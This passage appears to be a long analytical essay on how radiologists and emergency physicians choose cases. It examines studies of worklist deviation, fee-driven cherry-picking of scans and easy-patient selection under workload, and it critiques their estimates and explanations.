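The right-hand column comes from a robustness check in which Ibanez and colleagues added a separate term for each hospital. This lowers the basic slowdown from 9.1% to 5.0%, with a confidence interval of roughly 2% to 8%. Deviating still adds time, but how much depends a good deal on the model.

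The bottom row also calls for caution because the model uses instruments for whether a doctor deviated but takes the kind of case she deviated to as given. If a radiologist picks the shortest scan when she is tired, she will read it slowly because of her tiredness, but the model will count the delay as an effect of picking a short case. The evidence that deviating slows doctors down is therefore stronger than the evidence for how the kinds of deviation rank.

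The slowdown shrinks by about 0.9 percentage points with each year of experience, though Quartz reported that it remained significant even for the most experienced doctors. Experienced doctors also deviate more, so the total time they lose may not fall. If a new doctor deviates on 40% of her cases and takes 9.1% longer on each of those, her reading time rises by 3.6% on average. Two years later, on the study's estimates, she deviates on about 56% of cases and takes 7.2% longer on each, which adds 4.0%. She still reads faster than she did as a new doctor, because experience cuts her reading time by almost 5% a year whatever order she works in.

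Experienced doctors reorder their lists more, even though it slows them down. One possible reason is that a doctor never sees how long the same scan would have taken if she had opened the first case on her list. She does notice that short scans go quickly, and she may well credit that to the order she chose.

### The cost of searching the list

The researchers favour the explanation that radiologists slow down because choosing a case takes time. Ibanez told Quartz that searching the queue and deciding what to read next takes longer than people think. Quartz also noted that the researchers had not determined exactly why the slowdown occurred.

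The best evidence for this explanation comes from similar cases read in a row. When the next case in the assigned order happens to be similar to the last one, the doctor gets any benefit of repetition without having to search for it, and she reads about 1% faster. When she searches down the list for a similar case, she still gets that benefit but takes 6.2% longer than she would on an unrelated scan at the top of the list.

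Repetition seems to help in both situations. Among cases read out of order, those similar to the last one took about 2.6% less time than those that were neither similar nor the shortest, but this saving is smaller than the time lost by deviating from the assigned order. The hospital terms also reduce the net slowdown from deliberate grouping to 2.4% for a new doctor, and if the slowdown shrinks with experience as estimated, it reaches zero within about three years. The evidence that deliberate grouping fails to speed doctors up is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slows them down.

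A fixed search time could also explain why picking the shortest case appears to slow doctors so much. If a doctor spends 20 seconds choosing, she adds 17% to a two-minute scan but only 7% to a five-minute one, and the model measures the proportional increase. So the larger percentage for the shortest cases doesn't show that doctors spend longer looking for an easy scan than for any other.

Search time does not easily explain every result. Doctors took 1.6% longer when the first case on the list was also the shortest, even though they had not deviated. They may have looked through the list and found that the best choice was already at the top. A more direct check would be to test whether deviating adds more time on long lists, where there are more cases to look through. The models in the appendix don't let this added time vary with list length. They do show that doctors read faster when their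 lists were longer, so any extra search time on a long list would have to be separated from that overall speed-up.

### What the press figures imply

In the trade press, Quartz and Zipkin, in *Flexibility Can Actually Hurt Your Productivity*, both reported that deviating made readings take 13% longer. That figure doesn't match any single coefficient in the appendix, but it lies between the 9.1% for an ordinary deviation and the 15.1% for picking the shortest case, so it could plausibly be an average weighted heavily toward shortest-case picks. It is well above what the hospital terms would suggest.

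Pearson's *Rads who march to their own worklist beat cost their practices time* repeats two more figures from a Forbes blog that quoted the study. If the doctors had kept to their assigned order, they would have saved 2,494 hours a year, and the firm's annual profit would have been 3% higher.

The press figures are at least consistent with each other if the 2.4 million readings cover the same two and a half years as the earlier paper. That would make about 960,000 readings a year, of which 42%, or about 400,000, were out of order. Dividing 2,494 hours among them gives 22 seconds per deviation. If that is 13% of the normal reading time, a normal reading takes just under three minutes, which is quick but about what the Diagnostic Imaging columnist allowed for an easy CT.

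Twenty-two seconds is also a plausible time for scanning a list and choosing a case, which supports the search explanation. Averaged over all readings, it comes to about nine seconds per case, much less than the half-minute in the earlier queueing example. The total is about 26 hours per year for each of the 97 doctors.

The profit figure also depends on the firm being able to use the time it saves. The saving is worth more when lists are full, because if doctors are waiting for scans to arrive, finishing each one 22 seconds sooner mostly makes their waits longer.

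The findings also don't show that the firm should forbid deviations. The instruments capture deviations that depended on what happened to be on the list, and are less informative about those prompted by a call from a hospital, which may well be worth the extra 22 seconds. The researchers, as quoted by Zipkin, suggest that managers tell workers how much deviating slows them down, ask them when and why they do it, and test whether their reasons hold up. Useful deviations could then become part of the recommended order.

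### Effects on later cases

A doctor who keeps choosing easy cases might gradually get worse at hard ones. Ibanez and colleagues looked for a related effect by adding each doctor's past deviations to the model of reading time. They tried counting all deviations up to the current case, then only those from earlier shifts, and concluded that past deviations do not affect current reading speed.

The table behind that conclusion is hard to interpret. Both coefficients and their standard errors round to 0.0000, yet the coefficient for earlier shifts is marked as significant at the 1% level and indicates slower reading. The notes describe both measures as proportions from 0 to 1, and a standard error that small would be surprising for a proportion. By comparison, the standard error for the proportion of shortest-case picks in the current shift is 0.0145.

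If the measures are counts of deviations rather than proportions, a tiny coefficient could matter. A doctor at this firm would make about 4,000 deviations a year, so a coefficient just too small to appear in the printed figures could add up to a slowdown of around 20%. Nothing in the appendix indicates that the true effect is anywhere near that large, but the printed figures rule out a long-run effect on speed only if the measures are proportions. The test also covers speed on all cases together, and a doctor could get worse at difficult scans without her average speed changing.

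The short-run effect is clearer. After reading the shortest case on her list, a doctor took about 3.3% longer over the next one, 1.0% longer over the one after that and 0.4% longer over the third. These estimates adjust for the type of scan, so the slowdown doesn't simply reflect longer types being left. If doctors could tell from the list which scans would be simple and took those first, the remaining scans of each type might have been harder. The lack of any link between deviating from the assigned order and the number of images is some evidence against this. Another possible explanation is that a doctor who had started searching her list kept searching it.

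Whatever the cause, the effect doesn't seem to build up over the shift. The share of shortest-case picks so far in the shift had no detectable relation to reading speed, and the coefficient linked a higher share to slightly faster reading.

Slower reading might also be more careful reading, but the study's data can't show whether it was. In the earlier paper, Clark and colleagues gave up on studying quality because only 0.3% of cases had a recorded discrepancy, and many of those were requests for clarification, not mistakes. The log also had no information on what happened to patients after the report went back to the hospital. Doctors who took 15% longer over a short scan lost time, but nobody knows whether they missed less or more, or whether the patients whose scans they skipped came to any harm.

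All the estimates compare deviating from the list order with taking the first case, which a doctor can do without looking at the rest of the list. That option exists only because the company had an expected order. Without one, a radiologist has to choose every time, so she may spend time searching before every case, including those she would have read next anyway. She might also get quicker at choosing through constant practice. The company's data can't show which effect is larger, because its doctors could always take the first case.

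## Remote radiologists who choose from a shared pool

Unlike the doctors with assigned lists, a radiologist in a shared pool can leave the slow scans to her colleagues, and she can make more money by doing so if she earns a fee per scan. Lagzi, Quiroga and colleagues (2023) studied such a pool in *Negative externality on service level across priority classes*. Low-priority scans that paid well for the work involved had shorter turnaround times, and when the pool held many of these scans, higher-priority scans had longer turnaround times.

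The records come from an online platform that thousands of American hospitals use. A radiologist logs in from home, sees which scans are waiting and picks one. The data include more than 2.1 million scans covering 251 procedures, according to an announcement from West Virginia University, where Quiroga teaches supply chain management. The scans came from 62 hospitals, and 115 radiologists read them, an average of about 18,000 each. Radiologists inside hospitals typically earn a salary, but remote ones often earn a fee for each scan however long it takes, with a bonus for exceeding an annual target.

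### Equal pay for unequal work

The fees are based on RVUs. *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026), a fact sheet from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, explains that each service has separate RVUs for the doctor's work, practice expenses and malpractice costs. CMS adjusts these for local costs and multiplies the total by a dollar amount called the conversion factor. In 2026 the factor is $33.57 for doctors in certain alternative payment schemes and $33.40 for the rest.

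Suppose the pool holds the three scans below (an invented example) and a radiologist earns $33.40 per RVU. A different rate would change all three fees in proportion.

| Scan | Class | RVUs | Pay | Expected reading time | Pay per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head CT | Routine | 1 | $33.40 | 4 min | $8.35 |
| Chest CT, follow-up | Expedited | 1 | $33.40 | 10 min | $3.34 |
| Chest and abdominal CT | Stat | 2 | $66.80 | 16 min | $4.18 |

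The last column is the pay-to-workload ratio, using reading time as a proxy for workload. She earns $501 an hour reading head CTs like the first one and $200 an hour reading follow-up chest CTs.

If two radiologists share fifteen such head CTs and six such chest CTs, each has an hour's work. If one takes all the head CTs, she earns $501 and her colleague earns $200. If they split both kinds evenly, each earns about $351. The total is the same either way, so the first radiologist's gain comes entirely from her colleague. In AuntMinnie's *New technologies automate workflow, easing burden for radiologists*, an interviewee named Agbay also complains that cherry-picking inflates the picker's output and undervalues whoever reads the leftovers. The article isn't a neutral source, because it describes software that Quantum and GE Healthcare market as a remedy, but the arithmetic above doesn't depend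 on it.

Equal fees can cover very different amounts of work because the RVU depends on the billing code, and one code covers many degrees of difficulty. Some X-ray codes are vague about how many views an exam includes, so a radiologist can earn the same for two images as for more, according to Radiology Business' *New radiology research highlights inherent ‘unfairness’ in RVU system*. Caton, Wiggins and colleagues (2021), in *The Composite Severity Score for Lumbar Spine MRI*, found that the severity of degenerative disease in the lower spine predicts how long a radiologist spends on the scan, but the RVU does not adjust for severity. Agbay says that cancer follow-ups and exams of babies and older patients are also undervalued, and that the credit for non-contrast chest CTs and thyroid ultrasounds does not match the effort. Bergey, the practice head quoted in Health Imaging, names the same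 two kinds of scan as the ones that tend to stay on the list.

Krupinski, MacKinnon and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating RVUs as a measure of workload for use in assessing fatigue*, timed three radiologists reading 100 bone and joint cases. The correlation between RVUs and reading time was 0.215, so RVUs accounted for less than 5% of the variation in time. Part of the mismatch came from the setting, where trainees were present for 65% of the cases and lengthened them, and calls and other interruptions took up 9% of the time. Radiologists at home probably have fewer trainees and interruptions, so RVUs may track their time better. But cases also took longer when the radiologist consulted earlier scans, which happened in a quarter of them, and remote radiologists have to consult earlier scans too.

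Pay per minute also depends on who is reading. Kwee, Amasha and Kwee (2024), in *Reading Times of Common Musculoskeletal MRI Examinations*, asked 144 radiologists how long they take to read a knee MRI. The median was 8 minutes, and the middle half of the answers ran from 4.6 to 11.4 minutes. At the same fee, a reader at the fast end of that range earns about two and a half times as much per minute as one at the slow end. If she is faster by the same proportion on every type of scan, she will still rank the list as a slow reader would. But if she is fast at knees and slow at spines, and picks by pay per minute, she will favor the scans she is best at, which a department might welcome.

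### Four classes, four deadlines

The sending hospital gives each scan one of the four urgency labels, from hyperacute to routine, each with its own target turnaround time. A scan is late when it misses its target. The platform company's contracts commit it to a certain level of turnaround, so lateness matters to the company as well as the hospital.

Quiroga told West Virginia University that the expedited class had the highest percentage of delayed scans and that some of the delays were quite large. Expedited scans didn't necessarily wait longest, because a routine scan could wait longer and still meet its looser target.

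Expedited scans, such as one that holds up a discharge, are easy to neglect because they are no more clinically urgent than routine ones. A radiologist has little medical reason to read them first, and a financial reason not to if a routine scan pays better per minute. The delay hurts the hospital and the next patient waiting for the bed. Quiroga adds that delays annoy patients, whose satisfaction scores affect what Medicare pays a hospital. This is plausible, but the outcome in his study is turnaround time, not satisfaction or payment.

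### Which scans took longer

Among lower-priority scans, turnaround time fell as the pay-to-workload ratio rose. The researchers conclude that radiologists picked up high-ratio scans sooner. These scans are often quicker to read, which could explain some of the difference, but reading took little time compared with the whole turnaround. The researchers make this point in a passage quoted in Radiology Business' *Remote radiologists prioritize financial gain when choosing reads*, which dates the data to 2014–2017.

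Among high-priority scans, turnaround time rose with the scan's workload. Radiologists may have put off the heavier scans, but longer reading times are harder to rule out as the explanation here. If radiologists opened every stat scan after 15 minutes, one that took 5 minutes to read would have a turnaround of 20 minutes, and one that took 20 minutes would have a turnaround of 35, though both waited equally long. The sooner radiologists open urgent scans, the larger the share of turnaround spent on reading. The result for high-priority scans is therefore weaker evidence of avoidance than the result for low-priority ones.

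Quiroga stressed that the data don't suggest radiologists are putting off medically urgent scans. The scans they neglected had middling priority for administrative or operational reasons. The Radiology Business article opens more alarmingly, with a warning of critical delays in patient care.

His reassurance covers only urgent scans losing out to less urgent ones. Because so many scans are labelled stat, a radiologist could follow the labels perfectly and still keep a patient with a heavy scan waiting while she read lighter ones. How much this matters depends on how long the patient waits, and the abstract by Lagzi and colleagues gives only the direction of each effect, not its size.

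### How routine scans delay more urgent ones

Lagzi and colleagues found that when the pool held many low-priority scans that paid well for the work, higher-priority scans could take longer and were more likely to be late. If every radiologist followed the priority labels, the number of routine scans would hardly affect an expedited one, which would go ahead of them all and wait at most for someone to finish a routine scan already open. Lagzi and colleagues call the effect a negative externality, the economist's term for a harm that a choice imposes on other people. It is also a spillover, because an imbalance in the fees for one class of scan worsens the service for another.

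Each choice can do very little harm. Suppose two radiologists share a pool that contains the expedited chest CT from the table, due in 60 minutes, and some routine head CTs that take 4 minutes each to read. Both radiologists pick the best-paid scans first, and no new scans arrive.

- With 10 head CTs, each radiologist reads five. One of them opens the chest CT after 20 minutes and finishes it at 30, well within the target.
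- With 30 head CTs, each reads fifteen. One of them opens the chest CT after 60 minutes and finishes it at 70, ten minutes late.

Each head CT delays the chest CT by only two minutes on average, so none of the radiologists' choices looks serious. The fees also give neither of them a reason to read the chest CT first. If one of them had, the chest CT would have been ready at 10 minutes, and no head CT would have finished more than six minutes later than it did.

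A staff shortage could produce a similar pattern without any cherry-picking, because when there are too few radiologists, routine scans pile up and everything else takes longer too. A better test is to compare attractive and unattractive routine scans at equally busy times. Both kinds pile up when staff are short, but only the attractive ones should tempt radiologists away from expedited work. The effect appears for attractive scans in particular, which favours the cherry-picking explanation. This evidence isn't conclusive, because radiologists normally clear attractive scans early, so a large stock of them may itself be a sign that the pool is under unusual pressure.

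### Pay or ease

A scan can have a high pay-to-workload ratio because it pays a lot or because it takes little work. A radiologist who likes easy scans will therefore often choose the same ones as a radiologist who wants to earn more. In the table above, both would start with the head CT. Next, the one who goes by pay per minute would take the 16-minute stat scan, while the one who wants the easiest scan would take the 10-minute expedited one.

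With many choices, a researcher can use differences like this. The logarithm of the ratio is the logarithm of pay minus the logarithm of work:

log(pay / work) = log(pay) − log(work).

If radiologists choose scans only by pay per minute, doubling a scan's pay should shorten its wait as much as halving its work. If they choose only by ease, only halving the work should shorten the wait. Researchers could test which explanation fits better by using a model with separate terms for pay and work. The answer would still be uncertain, because scans that take equally long but pay differently are usually different procedures, and radiologists may prefer one because of their training or interests.

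A change in pay for one type of scan would be better evidence. If Medicare cut the fee for knee MRIs alone, they would be as easy to read as before, so a longer wait for them would suggest that radiologists were choosing by pay. The general cut described in MGMA's *Work RVU Efficiency Adjustment* (2025) wouldn't help much, because it takes 2.5% off the work RVUs of all services that doctors don't bill by time and so should leave the ranking of scans by pay almost unchanged. It would also help to see what the same radiologists chose when on a salary. The platform study reports no fee change and has no salaried group, so it can't cleanly separate the effect of pay from that of ease.

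Pay per minute doesn't explain the pattern among high-priority scans especially well. If radiologists chose by it throughout, it should predict turnaround for these scans too, but Lagzi and colleagues report a result about workload instead. That result could reflect a preference for easy scans, or just the longer time it takes to read scans with a higher workload.

Other studies also suggest that people choose easy work without a financial reason. Workers in Kagan's experiment had to finish every job on their own lists, so they couldn't leave the large ones to others, but they still tended to pick the smaller ones first. Kagan cites Rusou, Amar and Ayal (2020), who found in *The psychology of task management* that people tended to choose smaller tasks even when larger ones paid more per unit of time. Convenience can matter too. In the breast screening study *Nationwide real-world implementation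 of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the list showed which exams an AI system had tagged as normal. Some radiologists read all of those first in the AI-supported viewer, then switched to other software for the rest, partly because doubtful exams were easier to discuss with colleagues if everyone had used the same viewer.

So fees probably explain some of the choices on the platform, but correcting them might not stop radiologists from taking the easy scans first.

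### The proposal to hide attractive scans

Quiroga thinks that badly calculated RVUs are the likely root cause of the problem but that realigning them would cost too much. He suggests that the platform temporarily hide some routine scans with a high pay-to-workload ratio when they are still far from their own targets and expedited scans are about to miss theirs. In the example with 30 head CTs, the platform might hide them half an hour before the chest CT is due. The next radiologist to finish a scan would then see only the chest CT. Once she opened it, the head CTs would reappear for her colleague.

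He told West Virginia University that radiologists wouldn't notice and that a well-designed version would cost essentially nothing. The researchers don't report having tried this proposal. The department that switched to assigning cases automatically made a much larger change, since its radiologists could no longer choose at all.

An individual radiologist might lose money. Whoever opens the chest CT earns $33.40 in ten minutes instead of the $83.50 she would have earned from the head CTs. Her colleague gets the head CTs, so radiologists as a group lose nothing. Those who have been taking more than their share of the well-paid scans would lose the most, and they are also the most likely to notice that such scans disappear whenever an expedited one is nearly due. They could respond by slowing down until the list fills up again, like the radiologists Bergey describes. The chest CT would then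 be late anyway, and the head CTs would have been delayed without any benefit. A trial would have to track how long radiologists pause between scans as well as how many expedited scans meet their targets.

Radiology Business reports that the researchers also suggested scheduling the work so that each radiologist gets a balanced load, perhaps matched to specialty or preference. That would address the unfairness between colleagues more directly, because nobody could earn more by leaving the slow scans to someone else.

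## Emergency physicians who choose patients under load

Emergency doctors who share a queue can also leave the hard cases to colleagues. KC and colleagues studied whether doctors do this more when they already have many patients, and their conclusions changed between versions of the paper. The 2017 draft used two years of records from one hospital and concluded that choosing easy patients raises a doctor's productivity in the short term and lowers it in the long term. The version published in *Management Science* in 2020 used six years of records, with more than 230,000 visits. It concluded that doctors who favour easy patients appear to finish more patients per shift but do worse once the complexity of the work is counted.

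KC and colleagues also circulated the six-year results under the draft's title, so a citation of the working paper could mean either version. The draft calls the behaviour "task completion bias" and the published article calls it "task completion preference". Both versions also contain laboratory experiments on motives. Many Co-Authors, a website about who collected the data in papers that Francesca Gino co-wrote, has a page on the article.

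### How busy doctors chose

At the hospital in the draft, about five doctors were on duty, each caring for an average of 4.3 patients. Only 18% of patients were low-acuity, which KC and colleagues count as easy.

For each pick-up, the records show who was waiting, how many patients the doctor already had, and whether she took a low- or high-acuity patient. Her workload goes up by one whenever she picks up a patient and down by one whenever she discharges one. The model is a logit, which in simplified form is

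log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *θ* × (patients in hand) + other terms,

where *p* is the probability that she takes an easy patient. The other terms cover how full the department is, how many doctors are working, the time of day, the day of the week, the month, and each doctor's usual tendency to take easy patients.

KC and colleagues' draft estimates *θ* at 0.166. Since *e*^0.166 is 1.18, each extra patient already under a doctor's care raises the odds that the doctor picks an easy one next by 18%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 28%. A doctor who picks an easy patient 18% of the time would pick one about 21% of the time with one more patient under care, and about a third of the time with five more.

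The draft's "high-acuity" group contains 82% of all patients, so it must include many who were not in danger. A doctor who takes a sprained ankle ahead of a "high-acuity" patient isn't necessarily neglecting an emergency. The Kenan Institute's *Task Selection and Workload in the ER*, a summary of the six-year study from Staats's university, describes doctors choosing among non-urgent patients in a full waiting room. If that is right, the behaviour is less medically worrying than the draft's labels suggest.

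### Other reasons for the pattern

A doctor with eight patients may be right to leave a complicated ninth to a colleague who has three. The complicated patient gets more attention, and the busy doctor can still help by treating someone with a simple problem. The draft mentions, as a cause of the bias, that busy people may lack the mental capacity for another complex task, but this is also a good reason for the choice.

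The mix of waiting patients could produce the same pattern. KC and colleagues argue that patients arrive at random, so the mix doesn't depend on how busy a doctor is. But the patients still waiting are those nobody has taken yet. If doctors see the sickest first on a busy evening, low-acuity patients pile up and make up more of the later pick-ups, even if nobody prefers them. The draft's table of results has a term for how full the department was but none for how many easy patients were waiting. The draft describes the alternatives only as an easy patient or a difficult one, so the model may not fully account for the mix.

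The model fit also suggests that some doctors worked with a very different set of patients. The log-likelihood, a measure of fit that is better when closer to zero, improves from −30,513 to −14,658 in the full model, mostly because that model has a separate term for each doctor. A model that used only the overall share of easy patients would score about −44,000. The doctor's identity therefore predicts a great deal about whether the patient was easy, more than one would expect if all the doctors were choosing from the same queue with somewhat different preferences.

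One possible explanation is a separate area for minor cases, which many emergency departments have. The draft doesn't mention one, but if this hospital had one, a doctor might work there on some shifts and in the main department on others. She could look after more patients at once in the minor area because each needed less attention. Her workload and her share of easy patients would then rise together without her choosing either. The terms for individual doctors would not remove this effect, because it comes from differences between shifts worked by the same doctor.

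Doctors also partly control their own workload, since they decide when to pick up another patient. *Physician Discretion and Patient Pick-up*, a later study of emergency doctors, is subtitled "How Familiarity Encourages Multitasking in the Emergency Department". Anything that makes doctors comfortable with more patients at once might also change which patients they pick.

### Choices late in the shift

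The best support from elsewhere comes from *Association of Clinical Characteristics With Variation in Emergency Physician Preferences for Patients*, which examined 294,915 visits to 62 doctors at one academic hospital between 2010 and 2015. According to a summary in NEJM Journal Watch, doctors saw younger and healthier patients at the end of a shift than at the beginning. Late in the shift, patients also tended to have more clear-cut complaints, such as a wound or a cough, and fewer had complaints such as weakness or shortness of breath.

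Doctors' tendency to take certain kinds of patient disappeared when only one doctor was on duty. This is good evidence that doctors were choosing their patients, because a doctor working alone can't leave anybody to a colleague. However, shifts with a single doctor may have differed in other ways.

A doctor who chooses an easier patient late in a shift is not necessarily cherry-picking. A patient with unexplained weakness may need hours of tests, and a doctor who leaves in 40 minutes would have to hand that patient over partway through. It could be better for both patients if that doctor treats someone with a simple wound and a doctor who has just arrived sees the patient with weakness.

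This matters for the workload result because the number of patients a doctor has in hand changes over a shift. The draft's model has terms for the time of day, but the draft reports none for how long a doctor has been working. Some of the apparent response to workload could therefore be a response to the time left in the shift, or the reverse. The 62-doctor study supports the claim that emergency doctors choose among patients, but it doesn't test whether each extra patient in hand makes them choose easier ones.

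### Shorter stays for easy patients

The draft's evidence for a short-term gain is that easy patients had shorter service times. As in the radiology study, the model predicts the logarithm of time. The coefficient for an easy patient is −0.88, which corresponds to a service time about 59% shorter than for a comparable high-acuity patient.

That percentage is for a doctor with no patients in hand. The model's interaction term moves the coefficient 0.062 closer to zero for every patient she has. At the average workload of 4.3, the coefficient is −0.88 + 4.3 × 0.062 = −0.61, so the easy patient's service time is about 46% shorter. With nine patients in hand, it is 28% shorter, and with 14 the difference is gone, though KC and colleagues note that few doctors have that many. The advantage of easy patients therefore shrinks as workload rises, while doctors, on this account, become more drawn to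 them.

KC and colleagues interpret the shorter stays as a short-term rise in productivity. But the triage nurse's label is meant to separate patients who need a lot of care from those who need little, so the second group leaves sooner almost by definition. The result compares two kinds of patient, but to know whether choosing easy ones helps, one would need to compare two ways of choosing among the same patients.

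Service time is also a poor measure of how much work a patient takes, because doctors treat several patients at once. If a doctor is treating an average of 4.3 patients at a time and each stays 3.2 hours on average, Little's law implies that she finishes about 4.3 / 3.2 = 1.3 an hour. Each patient therefore takes at most about 45 minutes of her time. Patients spend the rest of their stay on things like waiting for blood tests, while the doctor sees other people. Service time also excludes any wait before a doctor picks the patient, so it does not capture the harm to patients whom doctors pass over.

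### More patients, less work

The published article comes closer to the right comparison because it looks at what a doctor finishes in a whole shift. KC and colleagues report that task completion preference appears to increase the number of patients finished, but is associated with worse throughput after they adjust for the complexity of the work. The abstract gives the direction of both results but not their size.

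The two measures can disagree, as an invented example shows. The draft's averages imply about 5.7 RVUs for a high-acuity patient and 2.6 for an easy one.

| | High-acuity patients | Easy patients | Patients finished | RVUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 8 | 2 | 10 | 51 |
| Doctor B | 6 | 5 | 11 | 47 |

Doctor B treats 10% more patients but does about 7% less work, measured in RVUs, so a manager who counted only patients would reward the doctor who did less.

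Residents (doctors in specialist training) at another hospital show a similar trade-off. *Harder, Better, Faster, Stronger?* covers 178,037 cases seen by 46 emergency medicine residents who graduated between 2017 and 2020. Each 50% increase in the odds of treating a patient who needed a high level of evaluation was associated with a 7.4% drop in patients seen per hour. This confirms that patients per hour is a misleading way to rank doctors whose patients differ. It doesn't show that the faster residents picked easy patients, since a resident who happens to get simple cases will also see more patients per hour.

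KC and colleagues found that doctors who chose easy patients had worse adjusted throughput. The change in patient mix can't be the only reason. If it were, a doctor would finish more patients, each needing less work, and her adjusted throughput would stay the same.

Perhaps each patient brings fixed tasks, such as taking a history and writing notes, that add little to a measure of complexity, so eleven patients would involve more of this work than ten. Doctors might also lose time by switching between more people. Or the causation might run the other way. A doctor with one very sick patient who needs her constantly may fit in a few quick cases between visits to that patient. Her choices would look like task completion preference, but the sick patient would be the reason for her low output.

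The weights could also create some of the gap. In the draft, an easy patient is worth about 46% as many RVUs as a high-acuity one but stays about 55% as long. The length-of-stay estimate comes from the version of the model that appears to leave out the interaction with workload. On these figures, easy patients bring in about 16% fewer RVUs per hour in a doctor's care. A doctor who took more of them would look less productive on an RVU measure even if she worked exactly as fast as before. Whether this applies to the published result depends on how the article measures complexity, which its abstract doesn't specify.

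The effect, whatever its size, applies to individual doctors and not to the department. If doctor B leaves three hard patients to doctor A, B's count rises partly because A's falls. The department gains only if the two together finish more work than they would have otherwise. The draft's comparison of easy and hard patients can't establish the short-term benefits to the system that it mentions. Fast Company quotes a co-author as saying that doing the easy things first helps in the short term. The published article supports this only if one counts patients regardless of what was wrong with them.

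### Slower doctors or slower learning

KC and colleagues suspect that doctors who stick to easy patients miss chances to learn. They test this very differently in the draft and the published article, and the draft's test is much weaker.

In the draft, the researchers estimated how strongly each doctor's share of easy patients rose with her workload, then split the doctors at the median. The half with the stronger tendency had 5.6% longer service times and earned 0.291 fewer RVUs per patient, also a gap of just under 6%. These comparisons adjust for whether the patient was low- or high-acuity.

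The effects that the draft calls "long-term" are differences between two groups of doctors over the same two years. The comparison does not track whether individual doctors learn over that time. Less able doctors might take longer with every patient and also choose easier ones under pressure, because they know they struggle with hard ones. In that case, choosing easy patients would be a symptom of being slow, and making these doctors take harder patients might slow the department down further.

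The split is rough, as the researchers acknowledge, and it may not separate doctors who chase easy patients from doctors who don't. In the draft, the basic effect of one more patient in hand is a 2.1-percentage-point increase in the chance of taking an easy patient. The adjustments to this effect for individual doctors average −1.7 points, with a median of −2.1. Such models are usually read by adding the two numbers. On that reading, the average doctor's chance rises by 0.4 points and the median doctor's doesn't change, so the "high" half would be the doctors who responded at all.

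Because this ranking uses percentage points, it also depends on how often each doctor already takes easy patients. An 18% increase in odds adds 3.6 points for a doctor who takes easy patients 30% of the time, but only 0.35 points for one who takes them 2% of the time. Two doctors with the same relative response to workload could therefore be placed in different halves of the ranking. KC and colleagues report that a logistic version, which works with odds, gave similar results, so this problem may have made little difference in practice.

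The size of the 5.6% difference is also uncertain, ranging from about 3% to nearly 10% depending on what else the model includes. Its reported standard error is only half a percentage point, which is surprisingly small for a comparison between two groups of doctors at one hospital. A possible explanation comes from the standard errors for easy patients, which are 0.056 or more in the short-term model but 0.007 or less in the long-term model, although both use the same 93,675 visits. The most likely reason for this gap is that only the short-term model accounts for similarities between visits to the same doctor. If the standard error of the 5.6% difference is too small by a similar factor, the difference could be due to chance.

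The RVU gap may arise simply because doctors in the "high" half take the simpler patients within each acuity group. Adjusting for acuity, a crude split between easy and hard patients, cuts the gap by nearly half, from 0.542 to 0.291, and a finer split might cut it further. This wouldn't explain why these doctors are slower, though, since simpler patients ought to leave sooner.

The same doctors had steadier service times. This finding remains in the published article, where KC and colleagues report that choosing easier patients helps doctors manage the variation. Steadier times are useful if the department has to plan nurses and beds around them. The steadiness could also be mostly arithmetic, because a doctor who avoids complicated patients when she is busy avoids the longest stays when they would be longest.

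### What the published article adds on learning

The six-year study relates the kind of patients a doctor treats to how her service times improve. KC and colleagues report that easier tasks are associated with less learning than hard ones. This is better evidence than the draft's split because a study of improvement can compare each doctor with her own earlier performance, so that if she has always been slow, her slowness isn't attributed to treating easy patients.

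Researchers usually describe this kind of learning with a curve in which each doubling of experience cuts the time a task takes by a fixed percentage. To compare two kinds of experience, they give each its own rate. Suppose, using invented figures, that doubling a doctor's experience with hard patients cuts her service times by 3.4%, while doubling her experience with easy ones cuts them by 1.4%. A doctor who shifted towards easy patients would still get faster, but more slowly than a colleague who didn't.

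Changes in a doctor's circumstances could produce the same pattern. Someone who is tired of the job or close to retirement might stop improving and start choosing easier patients at the same time. A doctor who is improving quickly might feel ready for harder ones. In both cases the choice of patients would be correlated with the rate of learning without causing it. A better test could use shifts when few easy patients happen to arrive and everyone has to take hard ones. If doctors who had more of these shifts by chance were faster months later, it would be hard to explain except by learning.

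It is also unclear what doctors are learning when their service times fall. *Predictors of Emergency Physician Productivity in a National Emergency Medicine Group*, which covers 2,099 doctors in 184 emergency departments, found that doctors saw more patients per hour the longer they worked at a site. Some of that gain may come from getting to know the nurses, the computer system and which laboratory is slow, which doctors can learn while treating easy cases as well as hard ones. Recent practice mattered very little, as each additional shift in the preceding weeks was associated with only 0.003 more patients per hour.

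*Trainee selection of tasks in postgraduate medical education*, which examines whether cherry-picking could help trainees, starts from the idea that people learn most from tasks slightly beyond what they can already do. A new doctor may therefore learn more by passing over a patient far above her level and taking one who is a little difficult for her than by following the queue. Her learning would suffer if she chose the kinds of cases she mastered long ago, but a patient's acuity level doesn't show whether the case is easy for her or only for an expert.

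### Why the radiologists slowed down

The radiologists with assigned lists took longer over a scan when they chose it themselves, while the draft associates easy patients with faster service. These findings don't contradict each other, because the first concerns whether the doctor chose the case and the second concerns how easy the case was.

| | Radiologists with assigned lists | Emergency doctors in the draft |
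|---|---|---|
| A case the doctor skips | Stays on her list | May go to a colleague |
| Looking through the list | Needed only to deviate | Needed for every choice |
| The clock runs from | The end of the previous report | The pick-up of the patient |
| Time spent choosing | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Easy case compared with | A similar scan read in order | A sicker patient |

The last row matters most. Ibanez and colleagues compared how long a doctor takes to read a head CT she picks out of order with how long she takes to read a similar one at the top of her list. The draft compares low-acuity patients with high-acuity ones. If the radiology researchers had compared head CTs with complicated cancer scans, they too would have found that easy cases are quick. KC and colleagues might have found no gain in speed if they had compared two patients with similar sprained ankles, one taken in turn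 and one picked out of order.

KC and colleagues attribute the difference to search time. Unlike a radiologist who takes the top scan, an emergency doctor has to look through the queue whichever patient she takes, so searching adds the same time to either choice and the easy patient is still quicker overall. This is plausible, though a doctor who took whoever had waited longest would need less time to choose than one who looked for an easy patient. The draft couldn't detect such a difference because it measures time only from after the doctor has chosen.

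Time spent searching for the next patient would probably matter little in an emergency department. Each deviation seems to have added about 22 seconds to the radiologists' work, which is less than 1% of the 45 minutes that an emergency patient takes.

When emergency doctors choose easy patients, their colleagues still have to treat the others. A doctor can finish her shift with a high patient count, while the longer stay of a patient she avoided appears in a colleague's record.

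## Laboratory experiments on why people choose easier tasks

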